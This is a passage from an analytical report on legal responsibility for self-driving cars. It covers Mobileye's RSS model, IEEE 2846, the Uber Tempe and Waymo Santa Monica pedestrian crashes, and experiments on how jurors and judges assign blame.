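Under RSS, a car on a main road has priority and may assume that people will stay on the pavement, but it must brake if someone steps out at a safe distance. If the man in the opening example steps out 40 metres ahead and the car holds its speed of 30 miles an hour, the car is responsible, because with the same figures as before it needs only about 35 metres to stop. On a typical residential street the man would have priority anyway, so RSS is stricter there than California's traffic code.

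Suppose he steps out only 25 metres ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a vehicle is not responsible if it hits a pedestrian because they entered the road without priority and inside the safe distance. But the 35-metre safe distance assumes that the car accelerates for half a second and then brakes at only 4 m/s². A car that holds its speed during that half-second and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 18 metres, so it could easily avoid him.

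The fifth rule closes this gap. When another road user has not responded properly, the car must make any available evasive manoeuvre that avoids the collision without endangering anyone else, including braking harder than the usual minimum. Without this rule, a car could brake moderately, hit the man and still comply with RSS. Like last clear chance, the rule puts responsibility on someone who could still have prevented the harm.

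Mobileye's explanations of the fifth rule differ on whether it extends to illegal manoeuvres. In the 2017 paper, an evasive manoeuvre is "legal" if it stays within the model's limits on acceleration and respects the proper response to other road users. This definition does not depend on the traffic code. A few months later, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, wrote in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017) that a car may cross a solid line or break other traffic laws to avoid a collision, provided it does not cause a separate one.

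A Mobileye product page goes further and says the car must swerve in such a case, even if that breaks rules about lane lines or shoulders. But in *RSS Explained*, Mobileye limits the duty to crashes that the car can avoid "safely and legally". Mobileye may have borrowed the word "legally" from the paper without its technical meaning.

The difference matters when a child runs out in front of a car beside a solid line. If the other lane is clear, a car that stays in its lane and hits her has broken the rule on the product page but complied with the one in *RSS Explained*. Shashua's version permits the car to swerve across the line but doesn't clearly require it. A developer that promises to follow RSS has therefore not said whether its car would swerve to avoid her. The product page's version best fits the rule's purpose, and the law may excuse a driver who crosses the line in such an emergency.

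### Choosing between two crashes

Under RSS, a car may not avoid one crash by causing another, even a much less severe one. Suppose a lorry drifts across the centre line towards a self-driving car, which can avoid it only by scraping a parked van. The car has to stay in its lane and brake, even though the lorry may still hit it head-on.

Shashua's reason is that judgements about severity are subjective and may miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car. This is a good argument when both vehicles have people in them and the crashes look similar. It is weaker for the parked van. Even a 1% chance that the scrape does $500,000 of harm to somebody inside would add only $5,000 to the expected cost, while a head-on collision might do $5 million of harm. Under Hand's formula, the remote possibility of a hidden passenger would not justify accepting the head-on collision.

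The restriction also keeps blame simple to assign. The van's owner did nothing wrong, so if the car hit the van, the car would be responsible under RSS. Shashua suggests society could change this by adding "blame transitivity", under which whoever started the chain of events is responsible for everything in it. The lorry driver would then be to blame for the damage to the van, and the car could choose the lesser crash. Mobileye left this out of the model but says it could be added.

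Tort law already allows something similar. A court could hold the lorry driver liable for the damage to the van, because a driver who crosses into oncoming traffic can foresee that someone will swerve. But this would not automatically clear the car's developer, because the van's owner could argue that braking would have been enough.

Blame transitivity would also help with a case that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave unresolved. A self-driving car is following another car at a safe distance. The car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the self-driving car, whose view of that vehicle was blocked, hits it. The self-driving car was entitled to drive as if the car in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The driver in front behaved improperly but was not in the collision, so nobody is clearly responsible. Blame transitivity would make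 that driver responsible. A jury could already find the driver negligent, since negligence does not require physical contact.

### Can a compliant car cause a crash?

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* says that a car following RSS will never start a dangerous situation and so will never cause an accident. The mathematical argument is that two cars cannot collide without first being in a dangerous situation, and that when a situation becomes dangerous, there is still just enough room for the proper response to work. If every road user responds properly, each dangerous situation ends in safety or a standstill, and no collisions occur. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof that cars following RSS do not collide lengthwise.

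The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover a front car that brakes harder than b_max, or a rear car that cannot brake as hard as b_min because the road is icy. It also assumes that the hardware and software work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, with a statistical argument.

Crashes will still happen when other people drive badly. The claim that the compliant car did not cause them depends on RSS's definition of responsibility, which treats a car as the cause only if it failed to respond properly. A court would treat causation and carelessness as separate questions.

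Mobileye replies that RSS matches human judgement closely enough for this not to matter. Shashua wrote that the company had found no scenario in which the two disagreed, after considering 37 types of crash that account for 99.4% of those in an NHTSA study. But in the published analysis, Mobileye left out vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects, and postponed analysing roads without clear lanes. It also decided for itself what people would conclude in each scenario, without comparing the results with verdicts or asking anyone else.

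If a driver fails to give way and the car with priority has time to stop but doesn't, RSS can put all the blame on the car with priority. Mobileye concedes that people would often blame the other driver as well. It defends the result as conservative because it aims never to clear a self-driving car that a human would blame.

RSS can also be harsher than a jury when someone runs out from behind a parked car. According to Mobileye's analysis, a car driving at a reasonable speed escapes responsibility only if it brakes and its average speed, from the moment the person becomes visible until the impact, is lower than the person's. If a child runs out at 10 kilometres an hour, the car must average less than that, which many careful drivers would fail to do.

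The disagreements are more serious when RSS clears the car. Ordinary care includes estimating what other people on the road intend to do, but Mobileye counts it as an advantage that worst-case assumptions remove the need to estimate "road user intentions". Suppose a boy is chasing a ball across the pavement towards a main road. If the car assumes that pedestrians there will stay off the road, it can keep its speed until he leaves the kerb, and by then it may be too late to stop. A careful driver would have slowed down on seeing the ball. If a jury found the developer negligent, the car's compliance with the RSS equations would not be a defence.

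Shashua denies that RSS is meant to make manufacturers immune from liability, but Mobileye concludes in its analysis that a "safety seal" based on the model should protect carmakers from "unreasonable and unwarranted" liability. These positions are compatible, though the scope of that protection depends on who decides what is unwarranted. A court would probably accept compliance with RSS as evidence of careful design, particularly on following distance, and still ask whether the car should have done more.

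### Starting from legal duties

RSS derives its rules from the motion of vehicles and is presented as an interpretation of the law. D'Amato and colleagues instead started with the law and worked towards software in their exceptional-driving principles, published in the *Journal of Law and Mobility*. They treat the traffic code, court decisions and the necessity defence together as a social contract for driving, and derive an order of priority from it. The car must first maintain its duty of care to every road user, then avoid harm, and then follow the traffic code. The four conditions described earlier for breaking a traffic rule follow from this order.

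Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving if the risk is reasonable. For instance, if the traffic code lets drivers cross into the opposite lane to pass an obstruction, the software may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction.

To put this into practice, the car's planning software keeps a "duty of care envelope" around the car, a minimum distance from others that depends on speed, road conditions and what other people can reasonably be expected to do. The envelope resembles the RSS safe distance, but D'Amato and colleagues say the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the law requires, because Mobileye designed it to guarantee no collisions.

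D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly cautious safety envelope can rule out evasive action, so a bigger margin is not always safer. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the car could escape into the next lane, where another car is 35 metres behind. If the required gap is 43 metres, moving over would count as an unsafe cut-in, even though the driver behind could probably slow down in time.

They agree with Mobileye that a car should not cause one crash to avoid another. If a pedestrian steps into the car's path while another vehicle is coming the other way, the car must brake as hard as it can in its own lane, even though it will hit the pedestrian. They base this more on rights than on uncertainty, arguing that a car should not breach its duty to one person to help another. They cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued that it is wrong to violate someone's rights to produce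 a better overall result.

This is stricter than the law D'Amato and colleagues derive it from. Florida's necessity defence weighs the harm caused against the harm avoided, so a human driver who scraped a parked car to save a child might well have a defence. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however severe. The software therefore doesn't have to compare injuries, but it must treat scraping the car as equivalent to hitting the child. A developer could not assume that a jury would agree.

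D'Amato and colleagues handle one difficulty with the necessity defence more sensibly. A developer could lose the defence if its automated car later turns out to have created the danger it was escaping, but they would still have the car avoid the injury.

### IEEE 2846 and the choice of assumptions

Mobileye and Intel promoted RSS to standards bodies and other companies. In China, an industry alliance approved a standard based on RSS in 2019, and the technology company Baidu adopted RSS for its Apollo driving platform. The IEEE, an international engineering association, set up a working group that Intel's Jack Weast chaired until 2022. Francesca Favaro of Waymo then became acting chair, according to IEEE (2022).

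The group also reviewed competing models (IEEE, 2021), including Nvidia's Safety Force Field, which moves a car away from unsafe positions regardless of who has the right of way, and Rulebooks, which ranks the rules a car should follow.

The resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022, does not require developers to use any of these models. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), it sets a minimum list of assumptions about how other road users might foreseeably behave in common driving scenarios, such as their speed, direction, braking and response time. IEEE therefore adopted the idea that developers should state their cars' assumptions about other road users, but the standard does not determine who is to blame for a crash.

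Developers still have to choose numerical values for the assumptions. A companion document, IEEE 3321, which the association published in April 2025, describes ways to choose and validate these values. IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* page cautions that following this guidance does not guarantee that the overall system is safe. According to IEEE (2026), the group published an amendment to the 2022 standard in May 2026 that covers more scenarios and kinds of road user.

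D'Amato and colleagues mention the legal scholar Henry Prakken's proposal that industry standards could help define what is reasonable for an automated vehicle. IEEE 2846 could do this to some extent, and would probably help plaintiffs more than developers. If a developer ignored a kind of behaviour that the standard lists, an injured person could cite the standard to show that the behaviour was foreseeable. A developer that considered everything on the list would still have to defend the numbers it chose, and under *The T. J. Hooper* it could not do so merely by showing that its competitors chose the same ones.

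## Two pedestrians struck by self-driving cars: Tempe in 2018 and Santa Monica in 2026

Developers also have to make assumptions about where people will walk. The software Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. On the evening of 18 March, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing in the middle of a block.

The final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself north along Mill Avenue with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was walking a bicycle across the road from the car's left to its right. About ten seconds before impact,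 the car began to accelerate from 35 miles an hour because the speed limit had risen to 45.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on but kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
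| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
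| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software repeatedly treated her as an object that had just appeared.

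The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted that Herzberg would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian and measured her speed, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this partly to a design that did not consider jaywalking.

Arizona law required Herzberg to yield to vehicles. Uber built its software on the expectation that she would, and the software discarded evidence that she wouldn't. A human driver who sees something large moving across the road can slow down before working out what it is, but Uber's car needed a stable classification before it could predict that Herzberg would keep moving into its lane. If the last clear chance doctrine required the software to have identified a person in danger, Uber could have benefited from the software's failure to recognise that Herzberg was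 a person.

### The delay before braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. It did not warn the safety driver when this delay began.

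Afterwards, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

Uber said it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. This is a real problem, as in the earlier example of cars that brake for motorcycles. But the delay applied to the most urgent situations, which Uber was relying on a human to handle. The NTSB accepts that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system under development, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

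Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. Even without the delay, braking within Uber's limits would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 miles an hour. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit on braking build-up to 20 m/s³. With the higher limit and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles an hour. These rough figures assume that the brakes responded immediately and that Herzberg was still in the way when the car arrived.

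### The braking system Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's.

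Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo. But in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, the standard car also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

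Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, with Volvo's system switched on. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system took priority. It had also changed its software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it, and to treat crossing in the middle of a block as a possible goal for pedestrians. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and did not hit Herzberg.

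For a design-defect claim, these changes suggest that a safer alternative was feasible. A plaintiff generally cannot use later improvements to prove negligence, although courts may admit them to show feasibility if the defendant disputes it. Uber would also have struggled to argue that a pedestrian in the middle of a block was unforeseeable. Its cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers had reported people crossing away from crosswalks. The drivers had even trained with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, though Uber's software did not take jaywalking into account.

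### The safety driver

Vasquez was supposed to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot over the brake, but her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Until the autumn before the crash, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person. The car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. People are bad at monitoring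 a machine that seldom fails, and their attention tends to get worse as the machine improves. A safety driver's lapse was therefore foreseeable, yet Uber's decision to delay emergency braking relied on the driver paying attention.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days of the crash. The family's lawyer did not reveal the terms, according to *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018). Courthouse News reported no sign that the family had sued, so no court decided whether Uber was negligent or its software defective.

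The prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

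Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). No one else was convicted over the death, although the company's design and staffing decisions had contributed to it.

The decision not to charge Uber is weak evidence about its civil liability, since a crime generally requires more than ordinary carelessness and prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, Uber could not have escaped liability by blaming Vasquez, because she was its employee. Tesla was better placed to blame the inattentive driver in *Benavides*, who was a customer.

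Herzberg's own fault would have been Uber's best argument for paying less. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away, and she would have been able to see the car's headlights. The level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment. Arizona has pure comparative fault, but also lets a jury clear a defendant completely if the victim was intoxicated and, as a result, at least 50% responsible. The family would have answered that Arizona drivers must exercise due care to avoid any pedestrian, and that the car had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds.

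The family could not have relied on the NTSB's report in court because federal law bars its use as evidence in damages claims. The agency also does not assign legal fault. The family's lawyers would have needed the car's data and their own experts to prove the same facts.

### The crash in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl on 24th Street in Santa Monica, California, while parents were dropping their children off at a nearby elementary school. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just let out a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left at a stop sign and was heading north when the girl crossed in the middle of the block.

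Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she came out from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her. She got up and walked to the pavement. Waymo later reported that she had minor injuries.

The federal agencies describe the moments before the crash slightly differently. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, wrote in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, the NTSB's investigators found that she had got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at the stop sign, then crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead. The queue matters for foreseeability because a driver passing a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time has more reason to expect a child to appear than one passing an ordinary parked car.

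The girl seems to have crossed most of the car's width before it hit her. The impact was near its right headlight, she ended up at the kerb on its right, and the directions suggest she came from the queue on its left. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her, much as the braking Volvo missed Herzberg in most of the simulations.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

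Waymo argued that a human would have done worse. CBT News' *NHTSA opens probe after Waymo strikes child* reports the company's claim that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 miles an hour, based on a peer-reviewed simulation. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at that speed as it has at 6 miles an hour.

The description matches NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), a model that Waymo researchers published in 2022. It represents a reference driver, the real or modelled human with whom an automated car's performance is compared. This driver is sober and never looks away from the danger, so the model sets a higher standard than the average motorist would.

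The model first estimates when the driver would respond. People on the road react when others do something they didn't expect. The researchers identify when the first surprising evidence appears and when it becomes strong enough to show that the driver must act. The longer the interval between these two moments, the later the modelled response. A child who bursts out from behind a car produces a faster response than a vehicle that drifts gradually out of its lane. The researchers fitted this relationship to recordings of human drivers in real crashes and near-crashes.

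The model then brakes or steers as people do in emergencies, and a simulation calculates whether the car still hits anything and, if so, at what speed. Waymo had earlier tested the method on 16 reconstructed fatal crashes in which the simulated driver had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided 10 and Waymo's software avoided 12.

This is a reasonable way to compare emergency responses, and far better than assuming one reaction time for every situation. But the response model starts when the conflict does, so it does not determine how fast a careful driver would have been going before the girl appeared. If Waymo gave its model driver the same starting speed as the robotaxi, the 14 mph figure shows the benefit of faster or harder braking from 17 mph, but not whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph.

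Wessling (2026), in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*, noted that the claim was hard to verify without video. The NTSB has footage from the car and a school surveillance camera, according to Santa Monica Lookout, so its investigators should be able to check the timing.

### The effect of a slower approach

Simple arithmetic shows how much the approach speed matters. Under constant braking, a car's speed after a given distance follows the equation

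v² = v₀² − 2ad

where v₀ is its speed when it starts to brake, v is its speed at the end, a is the rate of braking and d is the distance. Waymo's figures give the value of 2ad without any need to know the braking rate or the distance separately. With speeds in miles an hour, 2ad = 17² − 6² = 253. A car braking equally hard over the same distance would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if it had started at √253, or about 15.9 miles an hour, or less.

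| Speed when braking starts | Speed on reaching the girl |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | just under 2 mph |
| 15 mph | stops with about a tenth of the distance left |

On these assumptions, a reduction of just over 1 mile an hour would have been enough. Such a small change has a large effect because braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so a car loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance. A few metres of braking that would stop a slow car at first take little off the speed of a fast one.

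The calculation ignores the moment brakes take to reach full force, and it relies on approximate speeds from Waymo. It also assumes that each car starts braking at the same point on the road. A slower car covers less ground while its system reacts, which leaves more room to brake, and it gives the child longer to get clear. The calculation therefore probably understates the benefit of going slower. However, a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out, and the comparison works only if she runs out the same distance ahead of either car.

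The same approach can test how far reaction time explains the difference between Waymo's car and its model human. Suppose that both brake at 7 m/s² and that the car takes half a second to react. The human would have to start braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car to hit the girl at 14 miles an hour instead of 6. But if the same human had approached at 13 miles an hour, they would have stopped before reaching her, doing better than the robotaxi despite reacting later. The braking rate and the half-second are assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values.

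### Whether the car was going too fast

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January, five days after the crash, to find out whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution". In its opening notice, the agency noted the school, the time of day, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. It planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and near school zones, including whether they obey posted speed limits. It also asked Waymo how the company maps school zones and works out which limit applies. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

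The posted limit at the scene was 25 mph, but the crash happened only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible but does not follow from the published figures. The car could have left the school zone at exactly 15 mph and accelerated gently, at around 1 m/s², to 17 mph before braking. The car's data should show whether it was speeding in the school zone.

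If the car did break the lower limit, the girl's lawyer could ask a California court to presume negligence. The limit exists to protect children near schools, and judging by the arithmetic, 15 miles an hour would probably have been slow enough. Waymo would reply that a car is allowed to speed up after leaving the zone, so the violation did not necessarily cause a collision 40 feet further on.

If the car obeyed both limits, compliance gives Waymo only a modest defence. On the same assumptions, a car travelling at the permitted 25 miles an hour would have hit the girl at about 19, so the posted limit was too high for a car to avoid a child running out. The basic speed law would still apply, and under California's standard jury instructions, adults must anticipate the ordinary behaviour of children and take more care around them than around other adults.

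An academic interviewed in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* said that Waymo's cars follow the road rules they are given and keep to the speed limit. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that Waymo said its car had performed exactly as planned. As in *Barker*, a design can be defective even when the product performs as planned.

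Hand's formula gives a rough idea of what extra caution would cost. Driving 100 metres at 12 miles an hour instead of 17 takes about 5.5 seconds longer. If people value their time at $20 an hour and the robotaxi holds up three other cars, delaying four people in all, the delay costs about 12 cents. If hitting a child does $500,000 of harm on average, slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents at least one such collision in about four million trips past a school at drop-off time. The figures are invented, and slowing might cause a few rear-end collisions, but the threshold is low enough that a jury could find the precaution reasonable. Waymo's car was empty that morning, so slowing down would not have delayed a passenger.

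Waymo's best reply is that 17 miles an hour was already cautious. It was 8 below the limit, and many human drivers would have gone faster. The reply is strongest if the car had slowed down because of the school and the queue. It is weaker if the car was accelerating towards 25 after its turn, because the low speed would then have been partly luck.

Under Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the car would probably have been responsible. It slowed from 17 to 6 miles an hour, an average of 11.5 if it slowed steadily, and the rule for parked cars would clear it of blame only if the girl was running faster than that. A nine-year-old would have to sprint to do so. The rule is harsh, but like NHTSA's investigation, it concerns how fast a car should approach a place where a person may be hidden.

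### The investigations so far

By early December 2026, neither federal agency had published its conclusions, and there were no reports of a recall or lawsuit over the Santa Monica crash. The lack of a lawsuit is not very informative yet, because the girl's injuries were minor and California's two-year limit for most injury claims does not start for a child until she turns 18.

NHTSA was also investigating Waymo's cars for suspected violations of traffic law around school buses. In November it opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The main question about the Santa Monica crash, by contrast, may be whether a car that broke no rule should have been more careful.

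### How the two cases compare

Both crashes were foreseeable in general terms. Uber knew that people crossed roads in the middle of the block, and Waymo knew that children run out near schools. Uber's software, however, had no category for someone crossing where Herzberg did, and it discarded the movements that would have shown what she was doing. Waymo's car detected the girl and braked as soon as she appeared, so a claim against Waymo would have to concern hazards that the car could infer but not yet detect.

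The two cars therefore had very different amounts of time to react. Uber's car tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds and could have stopped in well under half the distance between them. Waymo's car had perhaps a second after the girl became visible, and it responded well in that time. It had a better opportunity to slow down earlier, when it could see the queue and the other children. A lawyer in Herzberg's case could point to a specific object in the car's data and ask why the car had not braked. The girl's lawyer would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable driver would have slowed below 17 miles an hour before she came into view. That is a harder case to win, though the evidence NHTSA listed supports it somewhat.

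The victims' own fault, by contrast, would help the defence more in Tempe than in Santa Monica. Herzberg was an adult who walked in front of a visible car at night, apparently impaired by drugs, and a jury could have assigned her a large share of the fault. The girl also crossed outside a crosswalk, away from the crossing guard, but California courts judge a child's conduct by what a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience would have done. Nine-year-olds know about traffic, so a jury might still assign her some fault, and perhaps some to whoever let her out in the queue, but it would be unlikely to blame her as heavily as an adult who had done the same thing. The usual defence that the pedestrian should have waited is therefore weakest outside a school, where a developer also has the most reason to expect pedestrians to cross without waiting.

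## How judges and the public assign blame: the experiments

If the girl hit in Santa Monica sued Waymo, jurors would have to decide how much care to expect of a machine. Researchers study such judgements with vignettes, short written scenarios that differ in only one detail, such as who is driving.

*Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports three of these experiments, all run in the UK. Each participant read nine scenarios about a vehicle facing a problem on the road. Five involved sudden danger, such as a pedestrian or a deer in the road, or a trailer coming loose from the car in front. The other four were less urgent: a slow cyclist, a stopped tow truck, a fallen bin and an ambulance stuck in traffic. The driver was a fully autonomous system for some participants and a professional for others, both with "an impeccable safety record". After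 each scenario, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they blamed the driver and how much they would trust that driver in future.

### Crossing the line

In the first experiment, the vehicle dealt with the problem by crossing a broken white line, which British drivers may do when it is safe. In the second, it crossed solid double white lines, which the vignettes presented as illegal. Some participants then read that the vehicle had a collision that caused minor injuries, for instance with a car backing out of a driveway, while others read that it had a near miss. In the third experiment, the vehicle stayed behind the solid lines.

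| What the vehicle did | Participants | Blame after a bad / good outcome | Extra blame for the machine | Trust in machine / human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed a broken line (legal) | 129 | 3.9 / 2.2 | Only in sudden danger | 5.2 / 7.3 |
| Crossed solid lines (illegal) | 152 | 5.5 / 2.9 | In both kinds of situation, about 0.7 points | 3.9 / 6.2 |
| Stayed behind solid lines | 171 | 3.5 / 1.5 | In both kinds of situation, about 0.6 points | 5.6 / 7.4 |

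Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge a legal manoeuvre by how well the driver carries it out, and expect a computer to react faster than a person. If the manoeuvre is illegal, people may ask whether the vehicle should have attempted it at all, and they think of machines as rule-followers. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not ask participants for their reasons. They also ran the legal and illegal versions as separate experiments with different people.

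The gap in trust was larger than the gap in blame, but it is weaker evidence of how people judge a crash. Participants who already distrusted self-driving cars gave the machine low trust ratings whatever it did, while their blame ratings were only weakly related to their earlier attitudes.

### Staying behind the line

The third experiment resembles the earlier example of the child who runs out beside a solid line. The vehicle obeyed the rule by braking in its lane or waiting. Participants read what happened next, and then what would have happened if the vehicle had crossed the lines. In the bad-outcome version of the pedestrian scenario, the vehicle hit the pedestrian. Crossing the lines would have avoided this but led to a near miss with a car backing out of a driveway.

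Zhang and colleagues expected participants to excuse the machine because people think machines follow rules. Participants instead blamed it more than the human driver in both urgent and less urgent situations. The average ratings printed for the machine (3.86) and the human (2.83) cannot both be right, because the ratings by outcome imply an overall average of about 2.5. The table therefore shows a gap of roughly 0.6 points, calculated from the test statistics.

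A developer therefore cannot avoid the extra blame simply by making the car obey the traffic code. Blame was fairly low, though. Even after bad outcomes it averaged 3.5 out of 10, and participants mostly put more blame on the pedestrian or whoever else had created the problem. Illegal crossings that ended in a collision averaged 5.5. The difference might mean that people prefer a machine to obey, but the comparison is biased in favor of the obedient car because some of the bad outcomes in the third experiment were only traffic delays.

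The outcome affected blame far more than the type of driver did. In the second experiment, a collision instead of a near miss added 2.6 points, although the driver made the same decision in both versions and could not control whether the other car backed into its path. Negligence law judges conduct by what the driver could have foreseen, so luck should not affect whether the driver was negligent, but courts hear only the cases that ended in harm. The result gives some support to Marchant and Bazzi's view that hindsight will sway juries. It probably overstates the effect, because there is less to blame anyone for in a near miss, and because the researchers paired every collision with a description of how things could have gone better and every near miss with one of how they could have gone worse.

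### How trial judges responded

In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested 967 judges at training conferences in the United States and Canada. Each judge read about one crash involving either a self-driving or a human-driven taxi from a company that used both. The judges also read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates.

In the first study, 531 judges from Minnesota, Texas and Ohio divided the fault for an injury. In the scenario, a jaywalking woman glanced at her phone to check that her daughter had got home from school. A taxi hit her without braking because a flash from a mirrored building had made the road look clear. The flash affected the car's sensors in one version and the driver's eyes in the other.

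On average, the judges put 52% of the fault on the defendant when the taxi was self-driving and 43% when a person was driving. In all three states, a plaintiff who is more than half to blame recovers nothing. If the woman had lost $1 million, a judge who assigned the average share in each version would award her $520,000 against the self-driving taxi and nothing against the human-driven one. Individual judges varied a good deal, and 67% of them would have let her recover something in the self-driving version, compared with 51% in the human-driven version.

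The human driver's name also seemed to affect how much fault judges assigned. Judges in Minnesota and Texas put 39% of the fault on the defendant when the driver was called Brad, 43% when he was DeShawn and 47% when she was Bonnie. They put 52% on the defendant when the car was a self-driving taxi, which was reliably higher than the figures for Brad and DeShawn but not reliably higher than the figure for Bonnie. The extra fault assigned in the self-driving case therefore depends partly on which human driver it is compared with.

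In the second study, 436 judges considered a case in which the company had accepted full liability after its taxi hit a man in a crosswalk. They had only to set compensation for his pain and suffering, which included lasting headaches and a stiff neck. The average award was $330,000 when the taxi was self-driving and $256,000 when a human drove it. The median was $100,000 in both groups, so the difference in averages came from the extremes. In the self-driving version, 6% of the judges awarded nothing, compared with 13% in the other. The difference between the groups was still statistically reliable in an analysis that allowed for a few very large awards.

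This finding is less secure than the one on fault, since more than a fifth of the judges gave no figure. Judges who identified as Republicans awarded an average of $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one, while Democrats awarded similar amounts in both versions.

### Crashes that someone else caused

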